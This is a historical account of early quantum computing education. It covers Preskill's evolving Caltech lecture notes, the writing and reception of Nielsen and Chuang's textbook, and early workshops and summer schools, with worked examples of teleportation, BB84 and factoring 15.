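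Chapter 3, *Foundations II*, extends the method to measurements. An experimenter can let A interact with another system, such as the pointer of an instrument, and then make an ordinary measurement on the combined system. If A is a single qubit, the resulting measurement on A can have three or more outcomes, which the original rules do not allow. The chapter also covers three standard kinds of noise, which the codes in chapter 7 have to correct.

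Most quantum mechanics courses said little about combined systems, but Preskill's students were working with two qubits by the second lecture on the foundations. He warned them that adding the second qubit would be harder than it looked.

The notes were harder for computer scientists. Immediately after defining a qubit, Preskill spends about eight pages on how electron spins and photons behave under rotation. He introduces symmetry groups, the Pauli matrices and conservation laws. He also mentions the Poincaré group, which describes the symmetries of space and time in relativity, but says this is not a good time to discuss it in detail. This material would help a physicist by connecting the qubit to something familiar, but a programmer who had read that quantum mechanics "may not be essential" could reasonably have felt misled. David Mermin's later course for computer scientists left out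 most of it, which suggests that beginners could do without it.

### Revisions, and a missing chapter

Because the notes were on the web, Preskill could correct them, rewrite them and add chapters whenever he liked. The changes have been large:

| Topic | Original version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Chapter 1, 30 pages | Unchanged since 1997 |
| States | Chapter 2, 40 pages | 52 pages, July 2015 |
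| Measurement and noise | Chapter 3, 62 pages | 66 pages, July 2015 |
| Entanglement | Chapter 4, 28 pages | 70 pages, 2001, incomplete |
| Information theory | Chapter 5, 64 pages | Chapter 10, 97 pages, June 2025 |
| Circuits and algorithms | Chapter 6, 91 pages | Chapter 5, 54 pages, July 2015, and chapter 6, 64 pages, November 2020 |
| Error correction | Chapter 7, 92 pages | 86 pages, March 2026 |
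| Fault tolerance | Chapter 8, never typeset | Handwritten notes |
| Topological computation | Chapter 9, 68 pages | Unchanged since June 2004 |

The typeset chapters now come to nearly 600 pages. The course page also has recordings of lectures from autumn 2020, which cover the first six chapters.

The information theory chapter is an example of how new research reached students. For ordinary data, the conditional entropy of A given B is the number of extra bits needed to specify A for someone who already knows B, and it is never negative. The quantum version is S(AB) − S(B), the entropy of the pair minus the entropy of B. For a Bell state, the pair has entropy 0 because its state is completely known, and qubit B alone has entropy 1, so the conditional entropy is −1. A paper posted to quant-ph in May 2005 explained what a negative value could mean. The holder of A can transfer A's state to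 the holder of B, and the two are left with spare entanglement to use later.

Preskill lectured on this result on 2 December 2005, about seven months after it appeared. The schedule lists his next lecture, in January, as a "rerun". In 2009 he taught the topic from handwritten notes, linked in his *Ph219/CS219 Quantum Computation* (2008), together with three research papers. The typeset chapter now has full sections on the topic, with proofs. Caltech students could therefore learn the material years before it was in the chapter, and anyone could download the handwritten notes.

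Readers also helped correct the text, which had many errors, and Preskill asks anyone who finds a mistake to e-mail him. On the second page of the 1998 version of chapter 2, for example, the equation that defines a linear operator A has a B where there should be an A. An expert would barely notice this, but it might confuse a beginner for half an hour.

Revision had drawbacks too. "Preskill, chapter 5" refers to information theory in a 1998 copy and circuits in a 2015 copy. Old copies remain on other people's websites, and a reader who finds one may not realize that a better version exists. Preskill also keeps earlier versions on his own page, but labels them as old.

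The most serious gap is chapter 8, on fault tolerance. Preskill has still not typed it up, more than 25 years after chapter 7, though the subject was close to his own research. The codes in chapter 7 are not enough to make a quantum computer reliable, because the gates and measurements that correct errors also make errors. In a badly designed circuit, a single fault can spread to several qubits and cause more errors than the code can correct. Fault-tolerant circuits prevent this spread and are the basis of the threshold theorem, the 1996 result that long computations are possible if errors are rare enough.

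Preskill taught his students fault tolerance in April 2009 from handwritten notes, a recent review article and a paper posted to the arXiv that month. The handwritten notes are also free, but someone studying alone has to piece the topic together from several sources with different notation.

Cambridge University Press has agreed to publish Preskill's complete book, but in the preface to the 2025 version of his information theory chapter he declines to predict when, because "they have been far too patient with me". A publisher's deadline might have forced him to finish, but the book's information theory would probably have stopped in about 2000. Readers instead got notes that were less complete than a book but more current.

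### Who used the notes elsewhere

One early user of the notes was Serge Haroche, a French experimenter who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on single photons and atoms. Professors at the Collège de France in Paris have to lecture on new material every year, and in 2001 Haroche chose quantum computing and taught it from Preskill's notes. Preskill (2012) tells the story in *Guest Post*, having heard it from Haroche over dinner in Leiden. Haroche was one of the field's best-known sceptics. He had co-written an article asking whether quantum computing was a dream or a nightmare, and had debated the question with Preskill on a panel in 1996. His choice suggests that the notes were useful even to people who doubted that a quantum computer would ever be built.

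Others adapted Preskill's 1998 notes. Peng's *Quantum Computation Lecture Notes* (2003), posted at National Taiwan University, credits them as its basis and opens with the same rules in the same order. Peng adds that a state vector can be written as a column of numbers, a small point that Preskill did not explain and many beginners would want to know.

The notes also reached courses on ordinary quantum mechanics. McGreevy (2015), in *Physics 130C Lecture Notes, Winter 2015*, names them first among the sources for a course at the University of California, San Diego. Lancaster University's *PHYS483*, a course on quantum information processing, lists them as further reading after two printed textbooks. One of those textbooks, by Michael Nielsen and Isaac Chuang, also recommends Preskill's notes. By 2005 Preskill was telling his students to use both that book and his notes.

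Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, mentions "Preskill's legendary notes" in *Lecture notes! Intro to Quantum Information Science*, but as an example of material too advanced for undergraduates. His own 2017 course had about 60 students, most of them in computer science, and he released separate notes for it.

These judgements, all by teachers, are good evidence that experts in several countries trusted the notes. But a place on a reading list does not show that students read them, and Haroche and Peng are the only two of these teachers known to have built a course or a text mainly on them. The judgements also do not show how far a student could get by studying the notes alone. Preskill made studying alone easier by posting problem sets with full solutions, seven in 2005–06 and nine in 2008–09, so that people outside Caltech could check their own work.

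Readers in other cities had to look elsewhere for the conversations available at Caltech. Students there could ask a teaching assistant, and after 2000 there was also the Institute for Quantum Information, where Preskill deliberately put computer scientists and physicists in the same office so that they would talk to each other.

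## How the Nielsen and Chuang textbook was built

Michael Nielsen, an Australian theorist, was a postdoc at Caltech working on a textbook while John Preskill was adding chapters to his lecture notes for much the same readers. Nielsen wrote the book with Isaac Chuang of IBM, and Cambridge University Press published it as *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information* in 2000. Researchers call it "Mike and Ike", after an American candy. Preskill kept revising his notes and never finished them. Nielsen and Chuang have hardly revised their book since publication, and the text on sale in 2026 is almost the same as in 2000.

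### From a thesis to a textbook

Nielsen and Chuang got to know each other at a six-month workshop in Santa Barbara in the second half of 1996. Almost everyone in the field passed through, but the two stayed the longest and had many lunches together, as Nielsen recalls in Zierler's *Michael Nielsen* (2022), an interview for the Caltech Heritage Project. That December Chuang submitted his doctoral thesis at Stanford. Simon Capelin, an editor from Cambridge University Press, happened to be visiting. Somebody handed him a copy, and he asked Chuang whether he wanted to turn it into a book.

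A day or two later, in a Borders bookstore, Chuang asked Nielsen to write a book on quantum computing with him. Nielsen was 22 and still a doctoral student in New Mexico, but he had been toying with the idea of a textbook for a year or two. He agreed without quite realizing how much work it would be. In the preface to *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information*, Nielsen and Chuang thank Capelin for shepherding the project "for more than three years". Nielsen moved to Caltech and then Los Alamos during that time.

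Nielsen and Chuang had different strengths. Nielsen worked on the theory of quantum information, while Chuang and his coworkers had carried out the first experimental run of a quantum algorithm, in 1997. They thank more than 50 people in the acknowledgements, including Peter Shor, Alexei Kitaev, Daniel Gottesman and David DiVincenzo. Many of the people who had created the field therefore had some influence on the book before it came out.

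In the preface, Nielsen and Chuang say the book should teach the background in computer science, mathematics and physics that a reader needs, then develop the field's central results in detail. They wrote for anyone with the training of a beginning graduate student in at least one of the three disciplines. In the University of Queensland's *UQ researcher co-authors world-first quantum computation textbook* (November 2000), Nielsen described the aim more simply, saying that people needed to learn the "basic language" of the field and that computer scientists found physicists' introductions to quantum mechanics hard to read. He also thought the field was mature enough for a book of lasting value.

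### Earlier books

The university, which Nielsen had joined that February, announced the book as "the world's first graduate textbook" on quantum computation and quantum information. At least four books on the subject had already come out. Three date from 1998: *Explorations in Quantum Computing* by Colin Williams and Scott Clearwater, *Introduction to Quantum Computers* by Gennady Berman and three co-authors, and a volume that Hoi-Kwong Lo, Sandu Popescu and Tim Spiller edited, *Introduction to Quantum Computation and Information*. The fourth was a 1999 book by the computer scientist Jozef Gruska.

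The three 1998 books do little to weaken the university's claim. In *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information* (2001), his review of Nielsen and Chuang for *Physics Today*, the Los Alamos physicist Daniel James describes all three as shorter and more introductory. The one that Lo, Popescu and Spiller edited is also a collection of review articles, so it doesn't teach the subject as one continuous course.

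Gruska's book is harder to dismiss because Charles Bennett, in *Endorsements*, a page of praise for Nielsen and Chuang's book, calls it a "text" and says that its computer science perspective and their physics perspective complement each other. Nielsen and Chuang also recommend it. Graduate students at Caltech had also been using Preskill's notes, which included exercises, since 1997–98, although no publisher had printed them.

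The university's phrase was therefore wrong, unless Gruska's book does not count as a "graduate textbook". On the same page of praise, the mathematician Michael Freedman more cautiously calls Nielsen and Chuang's book the first "comprehensive study" of quantum computation, which is easier to defend. James knew of no other book with the same scope or depth, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since he also listed several competing books that readers might want.

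### Two introductions for two kinds of reader

The main text has 12 chapters and 607 pages. The first chapter surveys the whole field in 59 pages. Nielsen and Chuang invite readers to think of themselves first as physicists, then as computer scientists, information theorists and cryptographers. They advise anyone who gets stuck to skip ahead and come back later.

The book follows its survey with a 60-page introduction to quantum mechanics and a 51-page introduction to computer science. A physicist could skim the first and study the second, and a computer scientist could do the reverse. These introductions addressed a problem that had troubled Andrew Steane and Bennett, who had only a few pages in their articles to explain one discipline to the other.

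The quantum mechanics chapter begins with almost 20 pages of linear algebra, including vectors, matrices and tensor products. The rules of quantum mechanics come next, followed by the density operator and the Bell inequality. Nielsen and Chuang discuss an experiment on electron spin in their opening survey, but a programmer can learn the rules without knowing anything about spin or waves. This was harder with Preskill's notes. The computer science chapter covers Turing machines, circuits, the complexity classes P and NP, and the energy that computation requires.

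Physicists could also learn from the chapter on quantum mechanics. DiVincenzo's review, *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information* (2001), calls the chapter's quantum mechanics "deceptively" elementary. He points to its careful treatment of tensor products, which he says conventional texts barely mention and physicists then forget and misunderstand. But Lov Grover recalled a postdoc who dismissed the book as too elementary because it did not assume that readers knew quantum mechanics.

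Nielsen and Chuang try to present concrete cases before general theory. The chapter on error correction, for example, starts with three-qubit codes and works up to Shor's nine-qubit code. It then gives the general conditions for a code to work, about ten pages in, and introduces the stabilizer formalism, a compact way to describe a large family of codes, 18 pages after that. Beginners need the early examples to see what the theory is about, although an expert could derive them from it in a few lines.

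Nielsen and Chuang did not expect everyone to read the chapters in order. A diagram in the preface shows which ones depend on which, and the preface suggests four courses:

| Course | Suggested chapters |
|---|---|
| Quantum computation, one semester | Parts of 1–3, then 4 (circuits), 5 and 6 (algorithms), part of 7 (hardware), and 8–10 (noise and error correction) |
| Quantum information, one semester | Parts of 1–3, then 8–10, 11 (entropy) and 12 (information theory) |
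| Both subjects, full year | All 12, with further reading |
| Introductory quantum mechanics for physicists | 2, the basics of 4, parts of 5 and 6, then 7 and a selection from 8–12 |

This flexibility limited how much the book could standardize training on its own. The one-semester course on quantum information skips 182 pages on circuits, algorithms and hardware, and the one on quantum computation skips 108 pages on entropy and information theory. A student might therefore finish the first course without studying Shor's algorithm in detail, or the second without proving Schumacher's theorem on compressing qubits.

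The last of the four suggested courses, and the most ambitious, would introduce physics students to quantum mechanics through qubits and circuits. Nielsen and Chuang thought that ordinary introductions relied too much on partial differential equations, which often hid the basic ideas. David Mermin made a similar case for teaching computer scientists this way.

### Exercises and further reading

Exercises appear throughout the text, next to the material they test. Most should take a few minutes. Cambridge University Press counts 598 of them, which would take about 50 hours at five minutes each. Nielsen and Chuang left some arguments out of the text and set them as exercises, because they thought readers had to work through them for themselves.

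Longer problems at the end of each chapter introduce material that did not fit in the text. A few had no known solution when the book went to press, and Nielsen and Chuang marked these "Research". DiVincenzo liked them because they took students straight to current work, and he joked that a future edition might have to include the answers.

The preface advises readers who struggle with many exercises to go back and look for a concept they have missed. This sensible advice assumes that readers can tell whether their answers are right, but the book has no solutions section, unlike many of Preskill's problem sets. Readers can instead ask one another on Quantum Computing Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site with a tag just for the book's exercises and passages.

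Each chapter also ends with a summary and a section called "History and further reading", which contains nearly all the citations. Bennett liked this arrangement because it kept footnotes out of the explanations. It also gave students a selected list of papers with context, which the preprint archive lacked. A student who had just learned why controlled-NOT and single-qubit gates are universal could look up which papers had proved it and in what order.

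For broader reading, Nielsen and Chuang recommend Preskill's "superb" notes and nine overviews of particular topics. Four of the nine are doctoral theses, including Gottesman's on error correction and Nielsen's own. In 2000, some of the best explanations of these topics were still in the work of recent students, rather than in textbooks as they would be in most established fields.

### Choices of notation

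Researchers had brought different conventions to the field from their own disciplines, so Nielsen and Chuang put a guide to notation at the front. They write |0⟩ as the column vector (1, 0) and |1⟩ as (0, 1). They use base two for logarithms unless they say otherwise, as information theorists prefer. In a circuit diagram, the bottom line carries the least significant bit. They generally write X, Y and Z for the operations that physicists call σₓ, σᵧ and σ_z. X swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩, Z reverses the sign of |1⟩, and Y does both, apart from an overall factor.

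The choice of σ_z|0⟩ = |0⟩ and σ_z|1⟩ = −|1⟩ needed the most explanation. Some physicists expected the opposite signs because they associated the value +1 of σ_z with an atom's excited state, which seemed natural to call |1⟩. Nielsen and Chuang instead followed the usual numbering of matrix entries, in which the first column of σ_z gives the result of applying it to |0⟩ and the second gives the result for |1⟩.

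As a gate on its own, σ_z has the same effect under either convention, because reversing both signs only multiplies the whole state by −1, which no measurement can detect. But the difference can cause mistakes when σ_z appears inside a longer formula. For example, exp(−iπσ_z/4) multiplies |1⟩ by i relative to |0⟩ in Nielsen and Chuang's convention, but by −i in the other, which gives the inverse gate. A student who combined a formula from an atomic physics paper with a circuit from the textbook could easily run part of a computation backwards.

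The quantum computing community already used this convention, as Nielsen and Chuang acknowledge. They wrote it down and explained it to the physicists who would find it strange. They also kept some awkward notation. H can stand for the Hadamard gate or for the Hamiltonian, the operator that describes a system's energy, and readers must tell which from context. The "π/8 gate" gives |1⟩ a phase of π/4. Its name makes sense only if one splits the phase evenly, giving −π/8 to |0⟩ and +π/8 to |1⟩.

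### Teleportation as a circuit

Teleportation is the last example in the first chapter's section on circuits. It begins on page 26, long before the formal rules of quantum mechanics appear. Alice has a qubit in a state she doesn't know and wants to transfer that state to Bob, who is far away. She can't read off the state's amplitudes or copy it, but she and Bob each hold one qubit of a Bell state, and she can send him ordinary messages.

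Suppose the unknown state is 0.6|0⟩ + 0.8|1⟩. Its probabilities are 0.36 and 0.64, which add up to 1. If Alice's two qubits come first and Bob's comes last, the three qubits start in the state

(1/√2)[0.6|0⟩(|00⟩ + |11⟩) + 0.8|1⟩(|00⟩ + |11⟩)].

Alice applies a controlled-NOT gate, which flips her half of the Bell state whenever the unknown qubit is 1. Only the second part changes:

(1/√2)[0.6|0⟩(|00⟩ + |11⟩) + 0.8|1⟩(|10⟩ + |01⟩)].

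She then applies a Hadamard gate to the unknown qubit. This replaces |0⟩ with (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ with (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, so the state becomes

½[0.6(|0⟩ + |1⟩)(|00⟩ + |11⟩) + 0.8(|0⟩ − |1⟩)(|10⟩ + |01⟩)].

Multiplying this out and grouping the terms by the values of Alice's two qubits gives

½[|00⟩(0.6|0⟩ + 0.8|1⟩) + |01⟩(0.8|0⟩ + 0.6|1⟩) + |10⟩(0.6|0⟩ − 0.8|1⟩) + |11⟩(−0.8|0⟩ + 0.6|1⟩)].

Alice now measures her two qubits. Each of the four results has probability (½)² = ¼, and each leaves Bob's qubit in the state beside it in the formula. Alice tells Bob which result she got, and he makes the matching correction:

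| Alice's result | Probability | Bob's qubit | Bob's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/4 | 0.6\|0⟩ + 0.8\|1⟩ | None |
| 01 | 1/4 | 0.8\|0⟩ + 0.6\|1⟩ | X |
| 10 | 1/4 | 0.6\|0⟩ − 0.8\|1⟩ | Z |
| 11 | 1/4 | −0.8\|0⟩ + 0.6\|1⟩ | X, then Z |

In the last case, X swaps the basis states and gives 0.6|0⟩ − 0.8|1⟩, and Z then reverses the sign of the |1⟩ term. Bob ends up with 0.6|0⟩ + 0.8|1⟩ in every case. The same gates and corrections work for any other amplitudes, so neither Alice nor Bob needs to know them.

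Teleportation doesn't copy the qubit, since Alice's measurement leaves her with only two ordinary bits, which contain no information about 0.6 or 0.8. It also doesn't send a message faster than light. Before Alice's message arrives, Bob has one of four states with equal probability. His average chance of measuring 1 is (0.64 + 0.36 + 0.64 + 0.36)/4 = ½. The off-diagonal entries of the four density operators are 0.48, 0.48, −0.48 and −0.48, which average to zero. Bob's density operator is therefore the same as for half of a Bell state, whatever state Alice started with.

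In the 1993 proposal for teleportation, Alice makes a single joint measurement to find out which of four entangled states her two qubits are in. The book's circuit replaces this with two gates the reader already knows and two ordinary measurements. A reader with no physics training can check every line with school algebra, which is probably why the example works so early in the book.

### Proofs that first appeared in full in the book

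Nielsen and Chuang also included results that no journal had yet explained properly. One of DiVincenzo's two examples is the Solovay–Kitaev theorem, which concerns the number of gates a quantum computer needs. Controlled-NOT and single-qubit gates are enough to build any operation. But there are infinitely many single-qubit gates, and a real machine, especially one with error correction, can perform only a few of them reliably. It has to approximate the rest with long sequences of those few.

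Robert Solovay and Kitaev found that the length of these sequences grows much more slowly than the accuracy, which keeps them from becoming impractically long. Improving an approximation from one part in a thousand to one part in a million takes far less than the thousandfold increase in gates that proportional growth would require.

The standard proof improves an approximation in rounds. Each round writes the remaining error as a product VWV⁻¹W⁻¹, where V and W are small rotations, and approximates V and W with existing gate sequences, whose errors largely cancel in the product. This multiplies the number of gates by about five and reduces an error ε to roughly ε^1.5, so the number of gates grows at about the fourth power of log(1/ε). Going from an error of one part in a thousand to one part in a million doubles the logarithm, so it takes roughly 16 times as many gates rather than a thousand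 times as many.

DiVincenzo says that Solovay and Kitaev had reported their results but not fully published them. A newcomer might therefore have had no complete proof of the Solovay-Kitaev theorem to study. Nielsen and Chuang gave one in an eight-page appendix, which DiVincenzo considered the clearest and most complete treatment available.

His other example is the security of BB84, a method of quantum cryptography that Bennett and Gilles Brassard published in 1984. Alice sends Bob qubits, each in a state picked at random from |0⟩, |1⟩, |+⟩ and |−⟩. For each qubit, Bob randomly chooses either to distinguish |0⟩ from |1⟩ or to distinguish |+⟩ from |−⟩. Afterwards they announce which pair they used each time and keep only the cases where their choices matched. Their bits should then agree and can serve as a secret key. An eavesdropper who measures every qubit will pick the wrong pair half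 the time and spoil about a quarter of the bits Alice and Bob keep, which they can detect by comparing a sample.

The difficult part of proving BB84 secure was ruling out every possible attack, including one in which the eavesdropper stores the qubits' effects in a quantum computer and measures them later. Dominic Mayers did this, and Shor and Preskill then found a more accessible proof. They first imagined that Alice and Bob share damaged Bell states and repair them with a quantum error-correcting code. Two qubits in a perfect Bell state can't be correlated with anything else, so measuring the repaired pairs gives a key that nobody else can know. Shor and Preskill then showed that, with a suitable code, Alice and Bob can get the same key from BB84 and ordinary data processing, without a quantum computer.

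The proof also shows how much noise the method can tolerate. If a fraction p of the bits disagree, correcting them uses up a share H(p) of the key, where H is Shannon's entropy. Removing whatever an eavesdropper might have learned while causing the disagreements uses up another H(p). At p = 0.11, H(p) is about a half, so the two steps together use up the whole key.

DiVincenzo credits Nielsen and Chuang with the first full explanation of this proof, which they wrote after many discussions with Shor and Preskill. The explanation comes at the end of the last chapter because it uses the codes from chapter 10. A student who had worked through the book could therefore follow a proof that specialists had only just simplified.

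These examples support Nielsen's claim that the field was ready for a textbook, but they also show that parts of it had settled only recently. They come mainly from DiVincenzo's account, and Nielsen and Chuang thank him in the book, so he was not a complete outsider. Still, he wrote for a specialist journal whose readers could easily have corrected him about who had published what.

### What reviewers found missing

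James and DiVincenzo both expected the book to become a standard text. They also thought it left out important subjects, though they sympathized with Nielsen and Chuang. DiVincenzo complained that the theory of entanglement was "almost entirely absent" and that the book omitted communication complexity and new methods of computing by teleportation, some of which one of the two had invented. James also noted the lack of entanglement theory, along with the omission of decoherence-free subspaces, which protect qubits from certain kinds of noise, and continuous-variable methods, which store information in quantities such as the strength of a light wave.

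Nielsen and Chuang defend three of their omissions in the preface. They thought research on measuring entanglement was promising but still too incomplete for more than a brief treatment, so they gave it 11 pages in the last chapter. They left out communication complexity because they feared anything they wrote would be obsolete before publication. They restricted hardware to one chapter because a fuller account would have required too much physics, chemistry and engineering.

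Nielsen and Chuang made their decision on entanglement even though it was Nielsen's own research topic. When the book came out, he compared the discovery of entanglement as a resource to the start of the Iron Age. The two seem to have asked whether even topics they cared about were stable enough to teach. This kept the book useful for longer, but a student who wanted to work on entanglement in 2000 still had to read the papers on quant-ph.

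DiVincenzo also thought the book was too long for even the most advanced graduate course and probably too hard for undergraduates. He predicted that a usable undergraduate book would need a completely different approach, probably from other authors. Bennett was more optimistic and thought an independent student with a good undergraduate background could spend "an enjoyable year" on the book and emerge ready for research. The two opinions are compatible, since a year is much longer than most courses, but neither man offered evidence from students.

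### Whether it came too early

DiVincenzo reported that some people doubted a book written so early in a field's development could have lasting value, but he disagreed. Nielsen thinks the timing was largely lucky. He told Zierler that two years earlier the book would have been "the wrong book at the wrong time", because many of the basic ideas matured in the middle and late 1990s, while he and Chuang were writing.

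In 2010 Cambridge University Press published a tenth anniversary edition, with an afterword by Nielsen and Chuang about what had changed. They judged that the theoretical foundations were still similar, though knowledge in many areas had advanced a great deal. The main ideas behind quantum algorithms were the same as ten years before, despite much effort. In their view, the book had brought readers close to the frontier of research in 2000, but by 2010 it gave them a foundation for reading newer work.

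One conjecture in the book had turned out to be false. The book gives a formula for the highest rate at which a noisy quantum channel can carry ordinary data when the sender prepares each signal separately. Researchers suspected that entangling the signals across many uses of the channel would not increase this rate, but Matthew Hastings showed in 2009 that for some channels it does. The formula for separate signals is still correct, and no theorem in the book depended on the conjecture, which Nielsen and Chuang had presented as unsolved.

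Other discoveries were surprising without contradicting the book. Robert Raussendorf and Hans Briegel found that an experimenter can carry out any quantum computation by preparing a fixed entangled state of many qubits, called a cluster state, and measuring the qubits one at a time. The choice and order of measurements determine the computation. This was surprising because physicists had generally assumed that a quantum computer must apply gates that preserve superpositions. The idea was not in the book, but a reader of its chapters on measurement and circuits would have had the background to follow it.

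The hardware chapter dated faster. It has nearly 20 pages on nuclear magnetic resonance, Chuang's speciality, which uses the magnetism of atomic nuclei as qubits, and 15 on trapped ions, but no section on superconducting circuits. By 2010 Nielsen and Chuang considered trapped ions the most impressive technology, and superconducting circuits were running simple two-qubit algorithms. Chuang later turned to trapped ions. Of the three explanations they gave for leaving material out, the lack of space for hardware looks the most fortunate, since a longer treatment would probably have aged badly.

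The 2010 edition left the main text uncorrected. In a blog post, *10th Anniversary Edition of "Quantum Computation and Quantum Information"*, Nielsen (2010) asked people who already owned the book not to buy it again by mistake. The publisher had suggested the edition to renew interest among booksellers, and the changes were "largely cosmetic". The list price fell from $100 to $75. Some statements were out of date. In chapter 1, for example, Nielsen and Chuang still wrote that nobody knew an efficient way to test whether a number is prime without randomness, although Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena had found one in 2002.

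There will probably never be a real second edition. When a graduate student asked for one in the comments on another blog post, Nielsen replied that he no longer worked on quantum computing and "certainly" wouldn't write it. One advantage of the fixed text over Preskill's notes is that teachers in different countries can refer to the same exercise by the same number for decades. But readers need newer sources to learn about cluster states or the disproof of the capacity conjecture.

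On the whole, the book was not published too early to serve as an introduction to the theory. Nielsen and Chuang naturally judge it sympathetically, but their afterword lists specific changes, and most are additions to the theory they had taught. The book would have been riskier if they had included everything that looked exciting in 2000.

### How often researchers cite it

The book has tens of thousands of citations, but counts differ. In October 2022 Nielsen put the number at about 50,000. A more recent bibliographic record gives only 22,736, but it wrongly lists Grover as a third author and 2002 as the publication year. Grover reviewed the book that year, so the record probably combines details of the book and the review. It may therefore have missed many citations, which makes 22,736 a poor basis for comparing the book with others.

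Google Scholar once ranked the textbook among the ten most cited physics books of all time, alongside classics such as J. D. Jackson's *Classical Electrodynamics*. Nielsen was delighted but warned that Google's coverage was incomplete and that it seemed to count some citations twice. He later wrote in *Biographical Background* that the book was the most cited work in physics of the past 30 years, based on Google Scholar data up to about 2015.

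Even the lower figure shows that researchers rely on the book when they need a standard definition or theorem. In an endorsement for the 2010 edition, DiVincenzo recalled that when a colleague asked him to explain an important point, he was relieved to remember that it was in Nielsen and Chuang and sent her there. Citations are a much weaker measure of how students use the book, because they miss anyone who worked through all 598 exercises and then took a job in industry, and they can include many papers by an expert who has read little of it.

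## What the summer schools and workshops taught, and to whom

A summer school is a short residential course, usually of a week or more, in which researchers lecture to students and newcomers. Someone working through Nielsen and Chuang's textbook alone has to choose which chapters to read and has nobody to ask when a step makes no sense. At a school, the organizers set the order of topics and students can question the lecturers. Physicists and computer scientists also get to know one another over lunch.

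Peter Shor's experience in 1994 suggests why meeting in person mattered. He sent out copies of his factoring paper before finishing it, and long afterwards he was still answering questions about mistakes he had already fixed. That April he met Charles Bennett and John Smolin at a theoretical computer science meeting at Columbia University. As he remembers it, he explained the factoring algorithm to them, and Bennett explained teleportation to him.

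### The Torino workshops

The earliest regular meetings took place in Turin, Italy, every year from 1992 to 1998. They were named after the Italian technology company Elsag Bailey and the Institute for Scientific Interchange. Giuseppe Castagnoli of Elsag Bailey helped the physicist Mario Rasetti organize them. In the foreword to *An exact relation between number of black box computations required to solve*, Castagnoli (2015) calls them the first international meetings on quantum communication and computation, and believes they were instrumental in spreading the subject. Castagnoli is not a neutral judge, but Shor also remembers the meetings starting with a handful of people and growing every year. According to Shor, they ended because they had outgrown their conference centre, the Villa Gualino.

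The Turin workshop was about quantum computation from the start. Shor presented his algorithm there in October 1994, according to slides for a later talk posted by the International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP) in Trieste. He had missed a broader workshop in Santa Fe that May, where about 40 physicists and mathematicians, a philosopher and a journalist heard talks on topics from black holes to chaos in arithmetic. The journalist recalls in Science News' *Shor’s code-breaking algorithm inspired reflections on quantum information* that the organizers had planned the Santa Fe workshop before anyone knew about the factoring algorithm, but most of the excitement there was about Shor's result.

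Workshops also produced research. Barenco and colleagues acknowledge that they did much of the work for their 1995 paper on elementary gates at a workshop in Turin. The group included experimental physicists and a computer scientist. Some of them already worked together at IBM, but the workshop gave people from several institutions enough time together to prove theorems.

John Preskill first met Benjamin Schumacher, whose papers he had already read, in Turin in 1996. He recalls the meeting in the blog post that prompted Ginsparg to count uses of "qubit". Schumacher later spent a sabbatical year at Caltech. In Turin, Preskill also met the physicist Asher Peres, who had described the three-qubit code for bit flips in 1985. Peres asked whether there was someone with a similar name in particle theory, and Preskill said that he was that person. Peres then told him a secret reason for studying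 entanglement, that it might be important in quantum gravity.

Twenty years later, this idea had its own summer school. In the announcement *"It from Qubit" Summer School at Perimeter Institute*, Gottesman (2016) invited people to two weeks of lectures in Canada on quantum information and fundamental physics, and described the two communities as still separated by serious barriers.

Preskill calls the 1996 meeting a summer school, while Castagnoli and Shor call the series workshops. None of the three describes any introductory lectures. Their accounts are therefore good evidence that people made contacts across disciplines at the Turin meetings, but not that beginners could have learned the subject there.

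### Five days in Toronto

The Fields Institute's *Summer School in Quantum Information Processing* was for beginners. It ran in Toronto from 14 to 18 May 2001, about six months after Nielsen and Chuang's book came out. The organizers were Richard Cleve of Calgary, Raymond Laflamme of Los Alamos, Daniel Lidar of Toronto, and Michele Mosca and Alain Tapp of Waterloo. The Fields Institute, a mathematics centre, paid for it together with the Perimeter Institute, the University of Waterloo and MITACS, a Canadian research network in applied mathematics.

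The organizers named two audiences: computer scientists who knew little quantum mechanics, and physicists who knew little about computation and complexity theory. They promised that roughly 80% of the lectures would be tutorials. The Fields Institute timetable had 22 lectures by 16 people:

| Day | Lectures |
|---|---|
| Monday | Introduction to quantum mechanics and quantum information (Nielsen, three lectures); introduction to algorithms (Peter Høyer) |
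| Tuesday | Algorithms (Mosca); searching (Tapp); error correction (Emanuel Knill); ion traps and quantum dots (Lidar); cryptography (Gilles Brassard) |
| Wednesday | Cryptography (Brassard); Bell's theorem and communication complexity (Cleve); error correction (Knill); nuclear magnetic resonance (Laflamme) |
| Thursday | Interactive proofs (John Watrous); limits of algorithms (Ronald de Wolf); simulating physical systems (Barbara Terhal); entangled photons (Aephraim Steinberg); public lecture on quantum computing (Shor) |
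| Friday | Knowledge of a quantum state (Bennett); hardware (Laflamme); adiabatic computation (Umesh Vazirani); channel capacities (Shor) |

The organizers expected the advanced material mainly on Friday. The other four days had 18 of the 22 lectures (82%), which fits their promise. But 82% overstates the share of less advanced lectures, because some of Thursday's lectures surveyed recent research. De Wolf's, for example, covered mathematical methods that researchers had mostly developed in the previous three years.

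The lectures were deliberately put in this order. In the abstracts posted by the Fields Institute, Nielsen assumed only basic linear algebra. Høyer, who spoke next, assumed only that students had "actively attended" Nielsen's lectures, and told them that Mosca and Tapp would extend his examples the next morning. Students on Tuesday therefore knew what the lecturer expected of them, which readers of preprints rarely do.

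Mosca's lecture shows that this could take a beginner as far as the factoring algorithm in a day and a half. It presented the algorithm in a form based largely on Alexei Kitaev's proof. Suppose an operation U multiplies a state |u⟩ by a phase, e^(2πiθ), and is applied only when a control qubit is in the state |1⟩. If the control qubit starts in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, the phase appears only in its |1⟩ term. The control qubit becomes (|0⟩ + e^(2πiθ)|1⟩)/√2, and |u⟩ is unchanged. More control qubits are used to apply U twice, four times, eight times and so on. A Fourier transform on the control qubits then gives θ as a binary number.

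To factor 15, for example, let U multiply a number by 7 and keep the remainder after division by 15. Starting from 1, this gives 7, 4, 13 and then 1 again, so the period is 4. Applying U four times changes nothing, so 4θ must be a whole number. θ can therefore be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and the computer returns each value a quarter of the time. A result of 1/4 or 3/4 reveals the period, but after 0 or 1/2 the computer has to be run again. Halfway through the period the remainder is 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. For larger numbers, the last step involves finding common factors, which an ordinary computer does quickly.

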